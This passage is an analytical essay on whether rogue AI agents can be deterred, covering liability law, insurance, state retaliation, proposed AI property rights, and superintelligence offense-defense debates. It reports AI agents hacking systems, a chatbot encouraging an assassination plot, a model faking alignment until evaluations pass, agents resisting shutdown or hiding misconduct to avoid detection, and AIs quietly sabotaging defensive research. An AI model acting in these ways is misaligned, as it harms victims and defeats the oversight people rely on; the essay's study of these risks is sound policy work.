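Deterrence also depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it took less than reasonable care, so a court has to decide what was reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was, which gives it a reason to run fewer dangerous tests and to adopt safeguards that no court would have thought to require. Strict liability may also discourage useful work, since a developer pays for all the harm but seldom captures all the benefit.

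Proposals in the US Congress differ on whether developers who took reasonable care should be liable. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a Senate bill with a standard close to negligence. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

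Current criminal law is a weaker threat. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. A developer who never wanted the break-in lacks that intent, and the agent is not a person. The law professor Paul Ohm testified to the Senate that hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to agents' actions, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC*. Some acts that would send a person to prison may therefore leave nobody liable when an agent commits them, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil warned, according to Stanciuc.

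Senator Josh Hawley, who co-wrote the Senate bill, predicted at a hearing on September 30 that developers would give more attention to training their models if they knew they would be liable, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The Hugging Face attack does not fit this prediction well. Victims and state governments could already sue OpenAI, yet the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Perhaps the law was too uncertain to worry the company, and legislation could make it clearer. Or perhaps companies racing each other give little weight to the risk of lawsuits even when the law is clear.

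### What followed from the 2026 incidents

The Trump administration has chosen lawsuits over new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making AI's creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety, Stanciuc reports. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, and said it would not tolerate delays.

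On September 30, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* relays a claim that the FTC also plans to seek testimony from their top executives, and notes that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection law.

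California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

California is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation (EconoTimes, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*, 2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack counted, it would be about $1.75 million. Either penalty would be small for a large AI company, though a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. California also wants a court order to stop the conduct, which could have more effect than the fine.

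In November, Australia's government accepted every recommendation of a review of the Medicare breach, including compulsory reporting of incidents and a regulator that can impose significant penalties (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Officials will also consider an offense of failing to prevent harm. That would avoid the problem of intent, though Edison points out that prosecutors would still have to show that a company neglected reasonable precautions, ignored warning signs or breached a clear duty. OpenAI will probably escape punishment for the breach, which the prime minister described as minor (HeadTopics, *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*).

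The reporting duty may do more for deterrence than the fines, because a company that can keep an attack secret has less to fear from any penalty. OpenAI says it learned of the June breach in August, and it notified the Australian agency on September 10. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that telling victims was at their discretion.

### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

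In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analyzed what happens when an injurer cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the developer can lose only what it owns, so it expects to pay only 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million.

A safeguard that costs $50 million and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage. It would save the developer only $5 million, so a developer that counts only its own losses won't buy it. Raising the damages a court can award makes no difference, because $1 billion already bankrupts the developer. And in a disaster bad enough to stop the courts from working, the developer would pay nothing.

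One response is to threaten the people who run the company with personal penalties. The Florida Attorney General sought to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable in a consumer protection suit that predates the July attack. An executive's fortune is also small compared with $100 billion. The threat of prison does not depend on wealth, but it is also limited because nobody can serve more than one lifetime.

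### Insurance, near misses and audits

Compulsory insurance adds a party that can pay for more of the damage than the developer can. If the law requires the developer to insure the first $20 billion of damage, the insurer expects to pay 1% of that, or $200 million, and has to charge at least that much. If the insurer halves the premium for developers that install the $50 million safeguard, the safeguard saves them at least $100 million and is worth buying.

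Insurance encourages safeguards only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Otherwise it charges both the same, and a safeguard saves the developer almost nothing. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base their prices. They can also go bankrupt, especially if a flaw in one popular model produces claims from many customers at once.

Another fix is to punish near misses. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes extra damages when an AI causes limited harm that could easily have been catastrophic. Suppose the developer has a 50% chance of a near miss, and the safeguard would cut it to 25%. If the extra damages are $500 million, the safeguard lowers the developer's expected payment from $250 million to $125 million. The safeguard again pays for itself, and the developer can afford these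 damages.

But heavy penalties for near misses give companies a reason to hide them. According to HeadTopics, Australia expects to give some protection to companies that report promptly. This encourages disclosure but also reduces the penalty. And an agent that behaved well until it could succeed would give no warning through near misses.

Audits can stop a dangerous test before it starts, regardless of the developer's wealth, but a model may pass an audit and then become more capable. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, observes that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that later training and added tools can extend a model's abilities. Supervising agents after an audit is also hard. *Senators Press for Liability and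 Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that agents often work too fast for detailed human supervision, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

### Charging the owners of hijacked equipment

In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests placing liability on the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, and uses to do something catastrophic. Because they can be made to pay damages, they would have a reason to secure their equipment. The secured equipment would also resist an AI that threats can't deter.

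Suppose an agent uses 10,000 hijacked computers to cause $1 billion of damage, and a court divides liability equally among the owners, so that each owes $100,000. An owner who puts the chance of this at 1% has an expected loss of $1,000, and should be willing to spend up to that much on a measure that removes the risk. Many small owners would never consider the risk, and some could not pay their share. Owners who discovered a break-in might also keep quiet about it.

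California's lawsuit rests on nearly the opposite principle, that internet users should not bear the cost of protecting themselves, as EconoTimes reports. Economists of law often look for whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which is probably the owner when a server has gone unpatched for two years. In the Hugging Face attack, however, OpenAI's models exploited numerous zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the defenders did not yet know about, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. Owners could not have patched those flaws in advance, though they can still limit how far an intruder gets.

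### Helpers who have something to lose

Terrorism researchers study attackers who may welcome death. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (2002), RAND researchers Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins argued for treating al-Qaeda as a system of leaders, financiers, suppliers, recruiters and foot soldiers, each open to different kinds of influence, rather than as a single actor. A banker who moves money for a suicide bomber may have a house, a family and a license to lose. Blocking the banker's part of the plan can also stop the bomber.

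A rogue agent would need similar services to get anything done in the physical world. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for errands. One listing was for delivering a cold Pepsi to the agent's user at a door in Barcelona. An agent could divide a crime into errands that look as harmless as this one.

Suppose an attack needs five helpers whom the agent cannot replace, and each has a 90% chance of doing the job. The chance that all five do it is about 59%. If fear of prosecution lowers each helper's chance to 50%, the chance that all five do it drops to 3%. An agent that can replace helpers who refuse does better, but each refusal also creates a witness who might call the police.

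The threat of punishment can deter only helpers who suspect something. Under the innocent agent principle, a person who unknowingly carries out part of someone else's crime is generally not guilty of it. Krook therefore proposes strict liability for users and hired helpers where the risks are common knowledge. That might make people ask more questions about odd jobs, but it would also punish some who could not have found out the answers.

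An AI may also find people whom prison does not deter. Krook describes Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man who told a chatbot in 2021 that he planned to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called the plan wise and told him he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted.

### Threatening states that launch or shelter agents

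Courts have little power over foreign governments. In *d/acc*, Buterin calls militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and concedes that liability does not apply to them. States can still threaten one another, and they may soon have reason to. Just Security cites a 2025 Anthropic report that a China-linked group used Anthropic's model Claude for cyber espionage with minimal human input.

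*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal for threats between states over AI, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each government would expect its rivals to sabotage any of its AI projects that threatened to upset the balance of power, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks or missiles. The proposal aims to prevent states from building a dangerous AI, not to punish them for using one. MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence and doubts that MAIM meets them. The last column of the table applies the same conditions to a state that launches or shelters an attacking agent.

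| Condition | MIRI's doubts about MAIM | A state that launches or shelters an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The act cannot happen without crossing the red line | AI research can advance in small steps | An attack crosses the line at once, but shelter can be gradual |
| The defender can monitor the line | Foreign research is hard to observe | Damage is often visible, but the state's role may not be |
| The defender can state the line clearly | The proposal does not define it precisely | "Attack" is easier to define than "shelter" |
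| The defender can carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably only delay a project | Sanctions can hurt the state without stopping the agent |
| The defender is willing to | Open strikes risk escalation | The same risk, above all against a nuclear power |
| The penalty outweighs the gain | The gain might be world dominance | The gain is often smaller, such as stolen data |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Leaders may panic or gamble | The state may respond, but may no longer control the agent |

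Retaliation against a state that uses agents looks more promising than MAIM on several of the conditions for deterrence, mainly because an attack is easier to recognize than a research breakthrough and less is usually at stake. Its particular weakness is loss of control. A government may be unable to recall its agent, or may never have known that one was running on its territory.

According to MIRI, MAIM's main flaw is that it lacks clear and effective red lines that rivals can monitor. MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop a project. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit, and AI hardware is more varied and widely spread. In tabletop exercises, sabotage slowed both sides but did not stop them. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which other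 states can observe. Such a line would also limit where a rogue agent could run.

The United States has made it easier to strike groups whose ties to a government are unclear. A 2026 presidential memorandum allows authorized private companies, under federal control, to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. According to Just Security, companies may target a group if intelligence agencies cannot clearly show that it is connected to a foreign government. A state can then no longer protect its hackers by keeping its distance from them. But the article warns that if companies lose control of AI agents used in these operations, the agents could harm bystanders or even cause a military confrontation.

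### Where the threats run out

Anonymity defeats most of these measures. A user who pays with stolen credentials or cryptocurrency is unlikely to be punished, however severe the penalties, unless investigators can trace the agent back to the user. Krook adds that nobody can establish what an unidentified user intended. It may still be possible to penalize the developer and the compute provider, so the pressure shifts to them.

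Developers lose control of a model once they release it openly. Anyone can download it, run it privately and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. The developer can take care before release but cannot withdraw the model afterwards. Australia's plan includes compulsory evaluation of open models, according to Computertrends, in *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. This evaluation comes at the last point when threatening the developer can make a difference, and it affects only developers who care about Australian penalties. In *d/acc*, Buterin thinks the problem is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed. If he is right, open models leave a gap mainly for less capable attackers, although the capabilities of today's frontier models may still be dangerous when open models reach them later.

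An agent that earns or steals enough to pay for its own computing has no user to sue and no operator who can call it back. Its original developer may still be liable for letting it escape, but a lawsuit would compensate victims without changing what the agent does. Companies that sell it computing power and people who do tasks for it can still be deterred, as long as they can tell who they are dealing with.

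In case liability is not enough, Buterin suggests a control on hardware. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Withholding a signature could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The control would not depend on deterring the agent or identifying its owner. But it would not cover consumer hardware, so an agent able to run on ordinary laptops could keep operating.

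## The case that AI agents can be deterred themselves

An agent with no user to sue and no operator to recall it might still refrain from an attack if it had something of its own to lose. Some legal scholars argue that engineers can build the expected penalty into the objective an agent pursues, and that legislatures can let agents own property that a court can take away. On this view, agents have nothing to lose only because of how people design them and because the law doesn't let them own property.

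### Why blame does not fit a trading agent

*‘Hard AI Crime’* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) develops the engineering version of the argument. Its main example is an AI agent that trades on financial markets with the sole goal of maximizing profit. By learning from its earlier trades, the agent discovers spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can fill them. Spoofing is a crime only if the trader already intended to cancel the orders when placing them.

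When a human writes the spoofing program, there is a person to convict. Nerantzi and Sartor give the example of Navinder Sarao, who spoofed US markets from Britain and, in their account, triggered the "flash crash" of 2010. His program left a digital trail that led the authorities to him. When the learning agent spoofs, there is a responsibility gap, because its owner neither intended the spoofing nor could reasonably have foreseen it. Nerantzi and Sartor call this a hard AI crime.

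Nerantzi and Sartor argue that the agent does not deserve blame either. It may have intended the spoofing as a means to profit, but criminal law also requires that an offender be able to respond to moral reasons, which is why courts do not convict small children. An agent of this kind responds to a fall in expected profit but not to the argument that cheating is wrong. Lawmakers seem to have to either loosen the requirement of guilt or leave the crime unpunished. Nerantzi and Sartor propose a separate system of sanctions for machines, which would aim only to prevent harm.

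The underlying theory comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 described criminals as people who compare the expected penalty with the expected gain. His critics object that real offenders know too little and calculate too badly to do this, and that punishing a person merely to discourage others violates that person's rights. Nerantzi and Sartor accept both objections for humans, but think neither applies to a machine that is designed to calculate and that, they assume, has no moral rights.

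### Building the penalty into the agent's objective

The argument assumes an agent that predicts the possible outcomes of each action, values them all in one unit, such as money, and picks the action with the highest expected value. The table gives the argument's example. Manipulating the market brings 10, and the authorities detect it 20% of the time. Even without punishment, a detected agent loses 2 through damage to its reputation. Lawful trading brings 2 whether or not it is detected.

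| Action | If detected (20%) | If not detected (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, with no sanction | 8 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Manipulate, with a sanction of 100 | −92 | 10 | −10.4 |
| Trade lawfully | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With no sanction, the agent manipulates the market. A sanction of 100 makes lawful trading the better choice, as would any sanction above 38. To be deterred, the agent only has to include the sanction in its calculation, not fear it. Nerantzi and Sartor would require whoever deploys such an agent to make sure its calculation includes the sanction. Even if the user pays the sanction, the agent counts it as a loss because its objective is the user's profit.

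They would set the sanction higher than both the harm to victims and the offender's gain, because the aim is to stop market manipulation altogether. Ordinary civil damages only make offenders pay for the harm, so, for example, an agent would still pollute if the product were worth more than the damage. But the sanction should not be infinite, because an agent may sometimes have a good reason to break a rule, as in an emergency, and the authorities may sometimes penalize the wrong agent.

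An alternative is to program the agent never to manipulate markets. Nerantzi and Sartor agree that engineers could build such an agent, and they would accept it as a way for deployers to meet their duty. They defend the cost-weighing design partly because it is simpler, with one mechanism handling both profit and compliance. It can also handle cases where paying is legally preferable to obeying, such as a contract that costs more to perform than to break. For the gravest crimes, such as homicide, they suggest that a hybrid design could treat the prohibition as absolute.

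An agent that weighs penalties against gains may find a way to lower the expected penalty. In the example, the sanction of 100 deters only if the chance of detection is above about 8%. An agent that learned to hide its orders well enough to reduce that chance to 5% would expect 4.9 from manipulation and would start again. A very profitable opportunity can also make the sanction too small. If manipulation brought 1,000 instead of 10, the sanction would have to be nearly 5,000, so whoever sets it has to foresee the largest gain on offer. An absolute rule does not have these weaknesses if the agent really follows it.

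The proposal also assumes that designers can decide what the agent pursues. They largely can for a trading program with an explicit formula for profit. Developers of language models have less control, because they reward and correct the model's answers and hope it learns the intended goals. *How to Count AIs* compares this to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, after which the puppy may conclude that the bedroom is allowed. Similarly, a model trained to avoid penalties might learn to avoid only penalties like those in its training. Nerantzi and Sartor themselves wrote in 2024 that agents of the type they described were still rare and mostly confined to laboratories and universities.

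### A game in which both sides strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein assume that an AI has goals its makers did not want. They argue that threatening such an AI with penalties is useless under current law. The AI is a company's property, and the company has every reason to switch it off or retrain it once those goals become apparent. An AI that expects this whether or not it attacks has nothing further to lose by attacking.

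They model the situation as a two-player game between AIs and humans. A human "attack" includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to AIs and the second is the payoff to humans.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
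| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave them alone, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for AIs in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000.

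The exact payoffs are arbitrary, but their ranking matters, and it depends on assumptions that Salib and Goldstein state, mainly that attackers have the advantage. If better defenses reduced the payoff from a surprise attack below 3,000, neither side would gain by breaking the peace, even without new laws. They also acknowledge that a different game might fit better, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

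The model covers AIs of what they call moderate power, a wide range of roughly human-level systems that could do great damage but might lose a conflict with humanity. A weaker AI can simply be switched off, as they think today's systems can. A much stronger one might defeat humanity at no risk to itself, in which case it would have no reason to bargain.

### Giving AIs something to trade

A legal right not to be deleted could give such an AI something to lose. Salib and Goldstein calculate that this could work, but only barely. If humans still exploited AIs but treated them somewhat better, humans might get 3,500 and AIs 1,500, so AIs would rather obey than fight and get 1,000. But if the 5,000 in the original table were 3,999, humans could not give AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving AIs alone. AIs would also doubt the promise, because every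 benefit to them would come at human expense and humans could later repeal the law.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations can. With these rights, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Today its owner could confiscate that time, and nobody would legally have to keep a promise to the AI. A single contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce a series of smaller contracts, such as one for each vaccine.

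In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. A surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000, but only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would do better to keep trading. They cite evidence from human conflicts, such as the lower level of religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other.

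The result depends heavily on how long the AI expects trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and write that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade carries a 1% chance of being the last, trades worth 3 each have an expected total of 3/0.01, or 300, however long the AI is willing to wait. For the total to exceed 5,000, the chance would have to be below one in 1,667, or each trade would have to be worth more than 50. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months would need very profitable trades.

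Trade also does not remove the danger of war starting from mistrust. If humans are about to attack, an AI still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. An AI that thinks humans are as likely to attack as to trade will prefer peace only if it would get more than 6,000 when both sides trade. If it puts the chance of an attack at 90%, it would need more than 14,000. Contract rights give each side a reason to want peace, but each side must also believe that the other wants it.

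Humans must also have something to sell. AIs could buy land or computers from them, but that trade would end after the sale, so in the long run humans would have to sell their labor. Salib and Goldstein think humans may be able to do this even if AIs become better at everything. If an hour of an AI's time is worth $1,000 in research and $100 in inspecting machinery, and a human does $20 worth of inspection an hour, the AI gains by hiring five humans for $100 an hour and doing research instead. It no longer gains if computing power becomes so cheap that it can run another copy of itself to do the inspections for less than $100 an hour. The AI might also gain more by taking the land and energy that the inspectors use.

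### Companies run by AIs

A right to own property deters wrongdoing only if a court can identify whose property to take. *How to Count AIs* illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their internet connection. The assistant then launches 17 copies of itself and recruits AI agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells the user that their home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection between the two networks.

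Its proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs. An A-corp could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. Every official act would need a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could delegate limited powers to other AIs. A victim could use the certificate to trace a harmful act to the A-corp, and a court could order the A-corp to pay from its own funds.

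To be deterred this way, an AI needs a goal that takes money or computing power to achieve, but it does not need feelings. Losing an expensive lawsuit would leave it with less to spend on that goal. *How to Count AIs* predicts that AI managers would guard an A-corp's resources and give power only to AIs that share their goals, since other AIs might waste or steal those resources. Badly managed A-corps would run out of money and close. The survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals, which courts could influence with fines.

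Fining a shared account deals with part of the problem of copies. Deleting one copy out of 1,000 barely harms the group, but a fine on an account they all rely on affects every copy. Salib and Goldstein likewise suggest treating copies as one decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. The method fails if the copies do not depend on the account, or if they spread their assets across many A-corps and let one A-corp take the blame.

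An A-corp can also be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too little to lose for the threat of a court judgment to deter it. Suppose an A-corp with $2 million could steal $5 million, with a 40% chance that a court makes it return the money and takes everything else it has. On average, it would keep $3 million from the theft and lose $0.8 million of its own, so the theft would be profitable. The threat would deter it only if it had more than $7.5 million of its own. A law could set a minimum level of assets or require insurance, although either would make honest A-corps more expensive to run.

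AIs with criminal plans would not volunteer for such a system, and *How to Count AIs* accepts that the law would have to require it, for instance by denying unregistered AIs access to American markets and rented computing power. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, on the grounds that they would be useful mostly for crime. Both proposals depend on checks when an AI rents a computer or opens an account, and an AI running on a stolen computer bypasses those checks.

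### Testing how an agent decides

Defenders can test deterrence on AI agents in ways that police cannot test it on burglars. They can put the same agent in the same situation thousands of times, erase its memory after each run, and vary the size of the penalty or the chance of detection. If the agent stops breaking a rule when the penalty rises, they have measured what deters it. They can then alter the agent before anyone deploys it. *AI Crime*, a research project outline from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, likens AI agents to children, who may intend a crime without being culpable, but notes that people can intervene in an agent's decision-making in advance. The project would reserve punishment for humans who fail to build in such a safeguard or who delegate carelessly.

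Repeated tests can reveal rare behavior. An agent that commits a crime in one run out of 1,000 has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 3,000 test runs, assuming it behaves the same way in tests as in use. Salib and Goldstein describe how the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned version of its model Claude, which reasoned that it should appear aligned until it had passed every evaluation. An agent like that could seem to respect penalties during tests and ignore them afterwards. Examining its internal workings might expose the difference, but Kolt warns that the decisions of AI agents may be uninterpretable.

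### An agent that values its survival

DeBardeleben warns that giving an agent something to lose can backfire, because the agent may resist shutdown, or hide its defects to keep its authority. He thinks a penalty can deter safely only if people can impose it reliably and it gives the agent no new reason to escape control.

A threat of deletion can deter an agent that values staying in operation, but that value also gives the agent a motive to resist shutdown, so the two effects are hard to separate. Suppose engineers raise the value from 0 to 150, and the agent has a 30% chance of blocking a shutdown but loses 5 by trying, whether or not it succeeds. The attempt is now worth 40 to the agent (30% of 150, minus 5). Before the change, it would only have lost 5 by trying, so it would not have bothered.

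This objection applies to some proposals more than others. Nerantzi and Sartor's trading agent values its user's profit, not its own survival. It has a reason to hide its spoofing, but it has a reason to resist shutdown only if shutdown would reduce that profit. The objection applies more strongly to an A-corp's managers, who need money and computing power to achieve their goals and could use both to defend themselves. *How to Count AIs* starts from the familiar worry that AIs with almost any goal will try to acquire resources, and treats this tendency as a source of leverage. Courts have that leverage only while they can seize the resources, and an AI that has grown rich through trade may be better able to put them out of reach.

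Salib and Goldstein would answer that a misaligned AI already has a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve its goal once it is off. Rights give it a reason to stay peaceful without creating the motive to resist. That answer works for an AI that already has long-term goals, but it does not justify giving such goals to an agent that lacks them.

### Promises that an AI could believe

A developer could also bargain with a single AI that it suspects of having the wrong goals. It could promise the AI some computing power for its own purposes, to be delivered later, if the AI reveals those goals and accepts supervision. The model from earlier in this discussion, which expects to be replaced soon, values an escape attempt with a 5% chance of success at 4. If the promised computing power is worth 10 to the model, it should accept if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the developer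 will keep its word. A more capable model with a 40% chance of escaping values the attempt at 39, so it would refuse the same offer even if it were certain to receive the computing power. The developer can therefore promise less if it bargains while the AI is still weak.

However, the AI has good reasons to doubt a developer's promise. Salib and Goldstein point out that an owner can today break any promise to its AI without legal consequences. Developers also test models with invented scenarios, such as the simulated companies in which researchers threatened models with replacement, so a genuine offer may look like another test. A developer could make its promise more believable by contracting with an independent trustee to hold the payment, or by building a public record of keeping its word to earlier models. If the law let the AI sue, the promise would not depend on the developer's goodwill,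 though the legislature could take that right away.

The developer needs assurance too. An AI that reveals one unwanted goal may be hiding another, and an AI that takes the payment may still attack later. Trading in small steps limits what either side loses if the other cheats, but it gives little protection against an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to win outright.

### Which attackers this could deter

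Deterrence that a designer builds into an agent is most likely to fail when the rest of the design has failed, because both can fail from the same cause (a common-cause failure). For example, an agent might break into a company's servers because its training gave it the wrong goals, or because somebody removed its safeguards. The same faulty training may have taught it the wrong lesson about penalties, and a person who removes the safeguards can also delete the term for sanctions from the agent's objective. Nerantzi and Sartor's method therefore offers little protection against a malicious user who controls that objective.

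The argument that AI agents can themselves be deterred applies best when a careful company deploys an agent that might exceed its instructions, as in the trading example, because the company has access to the agent and a motive to make it take penalties into account. Even then, deterrence works only if the prospect of a penalty actually makes the agent less likely to take the penalized action.

Legal rights and A-corps could extend deterrence to some rogue agents, because they can work even if the designer failed. The agent would have to plan ahead, need resources that it can get more easily by trade than by theft, and trust courts to protect what it earns. It would also have to be weak enough to fear losing a fight. A rogue agent that runs on stolen processors and seeks destruction for its own sake meets none of the conditions about trade, so nobody can offer it a contract that it has reason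 to keep.

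## The case that no fixed defense holds against a superior AI

An agent that nobody can threaten or bargain with still has to get past locks, filters and backups. Skeptics accept that these defenses work on a fearless attacker, but only one below some level of ability. A door that stops a reckless burglar may not stop a more skillful one. The sanction S no longer matters in a fearless attacker's calculation, so the result depends mostly on p, the chance of success, which rises with skill.

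The skeptics assume the attacker is a superintelligence, which *The Problem* defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. *AI and Cheap Weapons* compares it to chess programs, which even professionals can hardly ever beat, and predicts the same dominance in every strategic field at once. The comparison is loose because chess players start with equal pieces, while humans would start with the power plants, factories and armies. There are also physical limits that no amount of intelligence can get around.

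### Routes that nobody defended

Much of the argument took place on the forum LessWrong, where Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Abram Demski objected to Buterin's layers of defense, arguing that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method of attack than any that people could come up with. Another commenter, Cody Albert, added that the AI 2027 scenario features a biological weapon because readers can easily imagine one, and that identifying the most likely method would require thinking like a superintelligence.

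In a simple model, an attacker's chance of getting past the same defenses depends on how many routes it can discover. If defenders have closed 95 of 100 routes, an attacker able to discover 10 at random has a 42% chance of finding an open one, while an attacker able to discover 50 has a 97% chance.

Listing the attack routes that defenders have blocked can't refute Demski's argument, since the list may be incomplete. But his argument doesn't show that an open route exists, or how capable an attacker must be. It also applies less to measures that absorb harm, such as a hospital's generator, which works even if an attacker cuts the power in a way nobody foresaw. Kokotajlo concedes that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy if a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence does the preparing, but he doubts that such a rival will exist.

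Defenders usually discover open routes by being attacked. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* points out that engineers make most technologies safer by releasing early versions and learning from what goes wrong, which they can't really do when a failure could be catastrophic. Defenders can still run exercises and learn from smaller attacks, but neither would reveal a method that only a much more capable attacker could devise.

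### The weakest route

Attackers also choose among the routes they know. If a country stops 99% of attacks through software, 99% of those using disease and 80% of those by physical sabotage, a well-informed attacker will pick sabotage and succeed one time in five. Stopping 99.9% of software attacks wouldn't change that, but stopping 95% of sabotage would cut the attacker's chance to one in twenty. Because attackers can switch routes, which is called substitution, strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another.

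Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, use "single domain theorem" for the extreme case: if an attacker can win in one domain, and that win is enough for a takeover, the whole defense fails. They recommend layers of protection, so that one layer can stop attacks another misses, but this only works if the layers guard the same route. Three independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts together let through one attempt in 1,000. If each layer instead guards a separate route, an attacker who tries all three has a 27% chance of getting through at least once.

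The theorem is true almost by definition, so its importance depends on how many domains would each be enough for a takeover. If an attacker has to spread a disease, disable other countries' defenses and then defeat the survivors, with a 50% chance at each step, it succeeds only 12.5% of the time. Viliam, another commenter, expects a superintelligence to avoid such a fragile plan. It would discourage people from preparing, keep track of those who prepared anyway, and use several methods at once so that each made up for the failures of the others.

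A defense that prevents sudden defeat may still allow a slow one. Kokotajlo agrees that Buterin's measures could stop an AI from winning in a single strike, and says that real events would probably be messier than his own scenario. But even if France's power grid withstood hacking by a superintelligence, the country would still have to defeat a robot army built in the United States and China. Buterin relies on local control of physical security to counter this threat, but Lukas Finnveden doubts that AI systems run by American police forces could compete with those of the national military.

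Barten and Martin think the law also handicaps defenders. A rogue AI can steal money and break into servers, while an AI working for the police could act only after somebody had broken a law, and only within its own country. Defenders, though, have lawful access to money, staff and the help of the authorities. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favoring attackers and cybersecurity as moderately favoring them, but they call these ratings speculative and conclude that the overall balance is uncertain.

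### When AIs build the defenses

Demski also objects that in AI 2027, the best AIs design all new defensive technology and are allied with one another. If a filter or vaccine would hinder a takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Buterin's second-strongest AI, which was supposed to install the lamps and sensors, would then be on the attacker's side.

Tom Davidson replied that an AI would find it hard to hold back without being caught. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. A good idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could then train it to stop. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble.

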